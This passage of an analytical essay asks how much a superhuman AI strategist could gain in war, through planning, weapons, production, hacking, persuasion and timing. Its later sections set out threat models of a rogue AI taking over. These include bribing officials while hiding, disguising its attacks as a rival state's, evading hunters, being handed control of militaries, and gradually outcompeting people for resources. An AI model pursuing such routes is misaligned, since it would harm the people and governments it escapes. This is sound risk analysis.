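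Speed still has some military value of its own. The chess results suggest that extra thinking time can be worth as much as a rook or a queen. A staff that has a workable plan after one minute can spend the next eighteen improving it, and if the enemy has to act on his first idea in the meantime, the faster staff ends up with the better plan.

### From games to war

A program can practice a game and get exact results, which it can't do with war. Straka and colleagues' simulator can run 42.8 million turns of Generals.io a second on one graphics processor when the players move at random. At about 730 turns a game, that is more than 58,000 games a second, whereas war offers only a few dozen examples a century. Even with so much practice available, the agent could not at first learn from wins and losses on a full-sized map, because an untrained agent almost never finds the enemy's base. The researchers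 had to start with the two bases a few squares apart and move them further apart as the agent improved.

Armies can write simulators too, but a program trained in one will learn whatever wins there, including tactics that work only because the programmers got something wrong. The rules of a real war also change during the war. Whenever the makers of Dota 2 added new characters or items, OpenAI's engineers had to perform what they called surgery on their system. When an audience chose a poor set of characters for it, the system played badly and kept using tactics that didn't suit those characters. A general-purpose AI that could read about a new weapon and reason about it might adapt much better, but the victories of specialised programs are no evidence that it would.

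Chess pieces also go where the player sends them. A general's orders may arrive late, and the men who receive them may be lost, frightened or in league with the enemy, as Mir Jafar was at Plassey. This is a disadvantage for a strategist whose only skill is finding the best move, but it could help one who is also good at persuading enemy soldiers to defect. titotal expects betrayal, secret information and new technology to favour the more intelligent side in a real conflict, but points out that this side's shortage of resources could also be far worse than a missing queen.

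Although war is messier than chess, pessimists can reasonably argue that a machine might surpass generals by much more than it surpasses chess players. Chess players have studied one unchanging game for centuries, with a clear result every time, and a machine can still rise almost 700 rating points above the best of them. Generals get far less practice. The Air Force found that trained personnel produced unworkable plans about half the time, which fits this view, at least for unfamiliar problems. If people fight wars badly, a material advantage may help them less than an extra knight helps a grandmaster.

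But whatever makes war hard for people to learn makes it hard for machines too. Commanders have few examples to learn from, with unclear results, and an AI would have the same history to study. It could read all of that history and might reason about it much better, but it couldn't play itself 58,000 times a second unless someone had already built an accurate model of war. Generals.io also gives some reason for caution. The game has only a few thousand active players and nothing like the centuries of study behind chess, yet the agent's lead over the best human players is much smaller than Stockfish's lead over Carlsen.

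Handicap matches would be a better way to measure how much room there is for better strategy. Two teams could fight the same simulated campaign many times, one with an AI's plans and the other with a good human staff's, while a referee removed troops from the AI's side until the results were even. The RAID experiments already had most of what such a test needs, with a human enemy who didn't know what he was facing and pairs of battles that began from the same positions. But they kept the forces fixed and measured the change in the score, so they don't show how many soldiers the program was worth.

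## What an AI could change besides the plan of battle

A general fights with the weapons, factories, codes, allies and junior officers that other people have provided. On the morning of Waterloo, Wellington could not give his men better muskets or turn his newest lieutenants into veterans. Studies of generalship take these things as given because a commander can almost never change them on the eve of battle. The optimists' third premise, that an AI strategist would be a better general and nothing more, assumes that a machine would have the same limits. RAID did have them, since it could only give advice about a small city battle. But an AI with broad enough abilities to plan a campaign can probably also write software, improve a drone and negotiate with a minister.

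### Competence in every unit

Biddle's work on force employment suggests that skill throughout an army matters more than its equipment. In *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, Biddle and Long looked for the sources of that skill in 223 twentieth-century battles, measuring how many attackers died for each defender killed. Troop numbers, tanks, aircraft, artillery and how democratic each country was explained only 4% of the variation in that ratio. The share rose to 42% when they added years of schooling, recent coups and, as a crude measure of culture, each country's main religion. They think such traits affect how well an army learns doctrine and tactics.

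The 42% is less impressive than it looks, because much of it comes from American and Israeli forces doing unusually well against a few enemies. Without religion the figure is 8%, and the two religious pairings that matter most cover only the United States against Japan and North Korea, and Israel against its Arab enemies. Biddle and Long admit that the reason for this success may not be culture. Better generals could be part of it, but Israel's advantage lasted from 1948 to 1982 under many commanders, so it probably belonged to the army as a whole.

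The war in Ukraine lets us compare battles between the same two armies. In 2022, according to the military affairs website War on the Rocks, advances were fast where the defences were shallow or short of men. Russian columns that raced down the roads without support outran their supplies and suffered heavy losses. In the east, where Ukraine's positions were deep and well prepared, only cautious attackers with heavy fire support could push the defenders back. Tanks took part in both the breakthroughs and the stalemates, so having them doesn't explain the difference.

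Biddle's modern system takes years to learn, and a Washington Examiner review of his book points out that an autocratic state may be unwilling to give junior officers the freedom of action it requires. An AI needs training only once, and its owner could then run a copy in every drone and on every platoon's radio. A ruler who fears ambitious officers might prefer the software, though he would then risk every copy turning against him at once.

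Machines have so far taken over only small parts of this work. Grossman and Goldman describe Ukrainian drones whose operators choose a target while the drone is still outside the range of Russian jamming. Software then locks on to the target's image and steers the drone the rest of the way without a radio link. This replaces only the last part of a pilot's job, which is far less than a sergeant does. It is also unclear whether an AI speaking over the radio could keep frightened men together, as the best Union captains did. If every unit relies on the same AI, an enemy who finds a trick that fools one copy can use it against all of them.

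Even so, giving each unit a competent AI looks like a better use of the technology than putting a brilliant one in command of the whole army. In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) expect armies to keep letting local units decide how to carry out their orders. The reason, as summarised in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, is that central command is short of information rather than brainpower. Units at the front know things that headquarters doesn't. A brilliant central planner can't do much about that, but a copy of a competent AI in each unit can act on what the unit sees.

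### Weapons and factories

An AI could also design better weapons or find ways to build more of the existing ones. The RAND report compares the value of these two improvements using attrition equations from the First World War. In one version, Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. The number is squared because a larger force both fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets.

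ScienceBlog describes an imaginary battle between 300 autonomous jets, each able to kill nine enemy aircraft for every one lost, and 950 cheaper drones. Each side's strength is the quality of its aircraft multiplied by the square of their number, which gives the jets 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones 950², or 902,500. The drones win, with about 300 left. Under this rule, tripling the number of aircraft adds as much strength as making each one nine times as deadly. The report estimates that a Chinese J-20, a modern jet with a pilot, costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. A country could therefore buy 4.7 times as many robotic fighters for the same money, and each J-20 would have to be about 22 times as good to match them.

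Real battles don't follow this law closely, because it assumes that every unit can attack every enemy. In the battles that Biddle and Long studied, having more troops had no significant effect on the ratio of losses. That fits Biddle's view that numbers matter little without the modern system. If an AI supplied both skill and numbers, the two improvements might be worth more together than separately.

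Recent evidence about new weapons comes mostly from Ukraine, where people designed most of the drones, so it shows more about how much a new weapon can change a war than about what AI can invent. In *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, 2023), Biddle thought the change was small. He estimated that Ukrainian artillery, with drones to find its targets, caused about eight Russian casualties for every hundred rounds fired, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half their tanks in a year and a half, but Germany lost more tanks in 1943 than it had owned at the start of the year. Both armies had adapted by spreading out, taking cover and jamming guidance signals.

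That article assumed that artillery caused about 85% of Russian casualties. By the end of 2025, small drones accounted for up to 70% of casualties in some parts of the front, according to *America's Drone Delusion* (2025), and ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War* puts drones' share of casualties in the war at 80%, so Biddle's figures are out of date. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the changes in Ukraine add up to a revolution in military affairs, meaning a structural change in how wars are fought. But a new weapon can cause most of the casualties without changing who wins if both sides have it, and both Russia and Ukraine have used millions of small drones. If only one side had had them for two years, it would have been in a much stronger position.

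Whether an AI could give one side such a lead depends on how much of the work is thinking. AI is improving fastest at tasks like programming, where a computer can test the answer at once. But nobody can test a new engine without building and running it, perhaps until it breaks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise argues that even if a superintelligence worked out how to build a comprehensive missile defence, the time needed to build it might still depend on a country's existing factories.

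Inventing a weapon first may not be enough either. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany used tanks more systematically in the Second. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* cites the same British tanks as an example of first-mover advantage, which it says is often insurmountable. Both can be right if the lead is valuable but short-lived. Britain's tanks helped to win the First World War, and Germany then had two decades to learn from them before the Second.

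The supply of parts is another limit. Many countries depend on Chinese manufacturers for key drone components, which China could withhold. But some parts get through such restrictions. According to the US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Russia has used smuggled Western components, including Nvidia computing modules, to let its weapons find targets autonomously. A shortage of parts would probably slow an AI's weapons programme more often than stop it.

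### If material decides wars

Given these possibilities, part of the optimists' argument counts against them. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compared the effects of wealth, democracy and military capability on wars between states, and found that relative military capability predicted victory most reliably. In The Bulwark's *Why War Still Surprises*, the historian Phillips O'Brien bases a state's power on its ability to make the most advanced equipment in very large numbers. Biddle and Long measured losses in battle, and they allow that a much larger side might outlast an enemy it couldn't beat in the field, so their results are compatible with this.

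If material decides wars, as such findings suggest, then an AI that can produce more of it can decide them too. In the earlier model battle, an AI that made up a shortfall of two standard deviations in material would raise its side's chance of winning from 9% to 50% without improving the plan. A general would need a skill advantage of about 4.9 standard deviations to raise it as much. Optimists can cite the same findings to show that generals matter little, but the less generals matter compared with engineers and factory managers, the less reassuring it is that an AI could improve only slightly on a general.

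The reversal is only partial, because producing material requires material. A clever manager may get more out of a steelworks, but still needs the steelworks. If output depends mainly on how many factories, mines and power stations a country already has, intelligence can speed up production without letting a poor country overtake a rich one during a war. The optimists' argument then survives in a weaker form, and the important number is how fast an AI could expand industry, which we can't learn from military history.

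### Breaking into networks

Hacking requires much less industrial capacity than building weapons, and it can supply information that reasoning can't. In the earlier example of a defender choosing between north and south, an AI that read the defender's messages could learn where the reserve was without being any better at strategy.

AI systems have improved at this quickly. In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models then exceeded that trend. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed attacks on both of AISI's simulated company networks, but nobody was defending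 the networks and the model started with some access to them.

AISI has since built harder tests, including a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted weakness, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The two OpenAI models in the title broke through in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had turned off the safeguards that restrict the models' cyber abilities in public use. This is a sensible way to test what an attacker with an unrestricted model could do, but it doesn't show how well a military network with alert defenders would hold up.

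Evidence from real networks is less dramatic. The journalist Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026. Most used basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. Martin (2026) also reports, in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency found that the attacks had become faster and cheaper but exploited no new kinds of weakness.

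Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws. In one month of autumn 2026, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. According to the RAND report, AI should help defenders in the long run by letting programmers remove most flaws before they release their software. The British agency's Dave Chismon thinks attackers have the advantage for now, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely. Both could be right, since organisations take years to replace old software. If so, the danger is greatest in the next few years, and a strategist that arrives later may find far fewer flaws to exploit.

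Even a completely successful attack on a network has limits. An intruder may lose access once the owner notices, and can't reach machines that have no connection to the outside. Turning off an enemy's radar also achieves little unless aircraft are ready to exploit the gap.

### Persuading people

Clive's victory at Plassey and the conquistadors' native allies suggest that winning people over can matter more than any battle plan. An AI could negotiate with thousands of officers and officials at once and learn from each conversation which offers work. But nobody seems to have tested whether an AI could persuade a real enemy commander to betray their side, so there is no evidence on this comparable to AISI's evidence on hacking.

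Military writers have had to rely on imagination. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026) describes a fictional future in which an American AGI asks for control of all the country's defence systems, insisting that only it can stop a Chinese AGI from destroying the free world. The government agrees. This method of persuasion is plausible because the AI offers frightened people something they already want.

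Bribery has more obvious limits. An AI needs money, and must convince the person it bribes that it will keep its side of the deal. Unlike the East India Company when it won over Mir Jafar, an AI hiding from the authorities has no soldiers or reputation to back its promises, though it could pay in advance or pretend to be a foreign government. Its agents could also confess or get caught, and each new recruit makes that more likely.

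### Choosing when to fight

A government can improve its record by avoiding wars it would lose. Biddle and Long discuss this as a possible reason democracies win more of their wars than other states. Democratic leaders hear more criticism of their plans and expect voters to punish a defeat, so they may start fewer hopeless wars. In the 223 battles, democracies did slightly worse than other states once schooling, coups and culture were held constant. This is consistent with the idea that their advantage comes from choosing wars well, not from fighting better, but doesn't establish it.

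An AI could be more patient than any elected leader. It won't grow old, and it might be content to wait decades for a good opportunity. But waiting gives its opponents time to improve their defences or replace it with a newer model. A country under attack also has little choice about when to fight.

Better deception would help an AI to refuse battle. The RAND report describes hypothetical "fog of war machines", AI systems that coordinate decoys, false radio traffic and troop movements while no satellite is overhead. It argues that even a superintelligent searcher would struggle against them, because it can't analyse information it doesn't have. It also argues that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method quickly solves every large case. This second argument is weaker than it sounds, because a searcher rarely needs a perfect answer and approximate methods often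 work well. But missing information still favours the side that is hiding, so it might protect a rogue AI from the people hunting for it, just as it would hinder a state's AI hunting for an enemy.

### An AI with no army

The optimists' best reply is that an AI acting against humanity would begin with nothing for these methods to improve, since it would have no soldiers or factories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that for a dangerous system to cause harm, people would have to deploy it somewhere it had, or could gain, the access and opportunity to do so. People also own the data centres on which it runs. If material decides wars, the advantage lies with humanity, which has nearly all of it.

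Building up from a small base takes time. Suppose an AI controlled companies with 1% of its opponents' industrial output. If it doubled that output every year while theirs grew by 3% a year, it would need about seven years to catch up. That would be extremely fast for heavy industry, and others would notice long before the AI caught up. Governments that learned the purpose of the build-up could seize the factories or cut off their electricity while the AI had only a few percent of the governments' strength. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually in most cases, and argues that early detection would allow people to intervene in time.

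This is a strong argument against an AI that openly builds an army, but an AI might not need to build one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will replace human operators with AI because it will be faster and perhaps cheaper. Armed forces that did this would give the AI the military force it lacked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a similar process in the economy, where AI systems that use land, energy and raw materials more efficiently than people could gradually outcompete them for those resources. A company that outbids others for a power station doesn't look like an enemy preparing for war, and perhaps nobody decided that it should become one.

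People might also notice the danger but find it hard to act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that human control requires enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop it. An organisation might keep the authority to shut an AI down but have no acceptable way to run essential services without it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise asked participants playing senior American officials to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who was responsible. Until they knew, they could hardly unite other countries against the attacker. An AI that made its attack look like a rival government's work might get its enemies to fight each other.

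Another RAND analysis, Vermeer's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), describes some options for dealing with an AI that has already spread around the world, such as designing a "hunter-killer" AI to destroy it or shutting down parts of the internet. Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, and that governments should plan before a crisis and try above all to prevent one. But an AI that people can't delete might still be unable to defeat them, because it would depend on them for electricity and replacement chips until it had robots that could do the work. People's material advantage therefore protects them quite well against an AI that has to fight for everything it needs, but much less well if they have already put it in charge.

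### A state that already has one

A government with a superhuman strategist can use nearly all these methods openly. It has soldiers to equip, factories to improve and the legal authority to spend money on both. It can test weapons on its own ranges and doesn't have to hide what its data centres are for. Together, even modest improvements in each of these areas could give it a large advantage over a rival of similar size.

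The state's main difficulties are different from those of an AI acting alone. Grossman and Goldman list many ways military AI projects fail, including poor data, models that never leave the laboratory and users who are too poorly trained to work with them. They also regard the shortage of good data on war as a fundamental limit. Rivals can also copy what works. Scharre (2026) thinks the conflict with Iran gave the United States its first experience of an era in which cheap drones and AI let weaker opponents fight more effectively than their strength would suggest. If the technology spreads this quickly, the strongest army may gain the least from it.

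*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that the country leading in AI would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage if the technology spread gradually through the world's economies. To gain one, the leader would also have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. As Weisiger argues, that is extremely hard, and better planning or more drones would not be enough. But against a country without nuclear weapons, a state could gain a great deal from AI even if it fell far short of a decisive advantage in this sense.

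The two cases can also merge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that states racing to develop superintelligence could lose control of it altogether. A government that was losing such a race, or feared it might, would have a strong reason to let its AI run more of its army, networks and arms factories with less supervision. If that AI then turned out to have goals of its own, it would already be running parts of the military and industry that it could use to pursue them.
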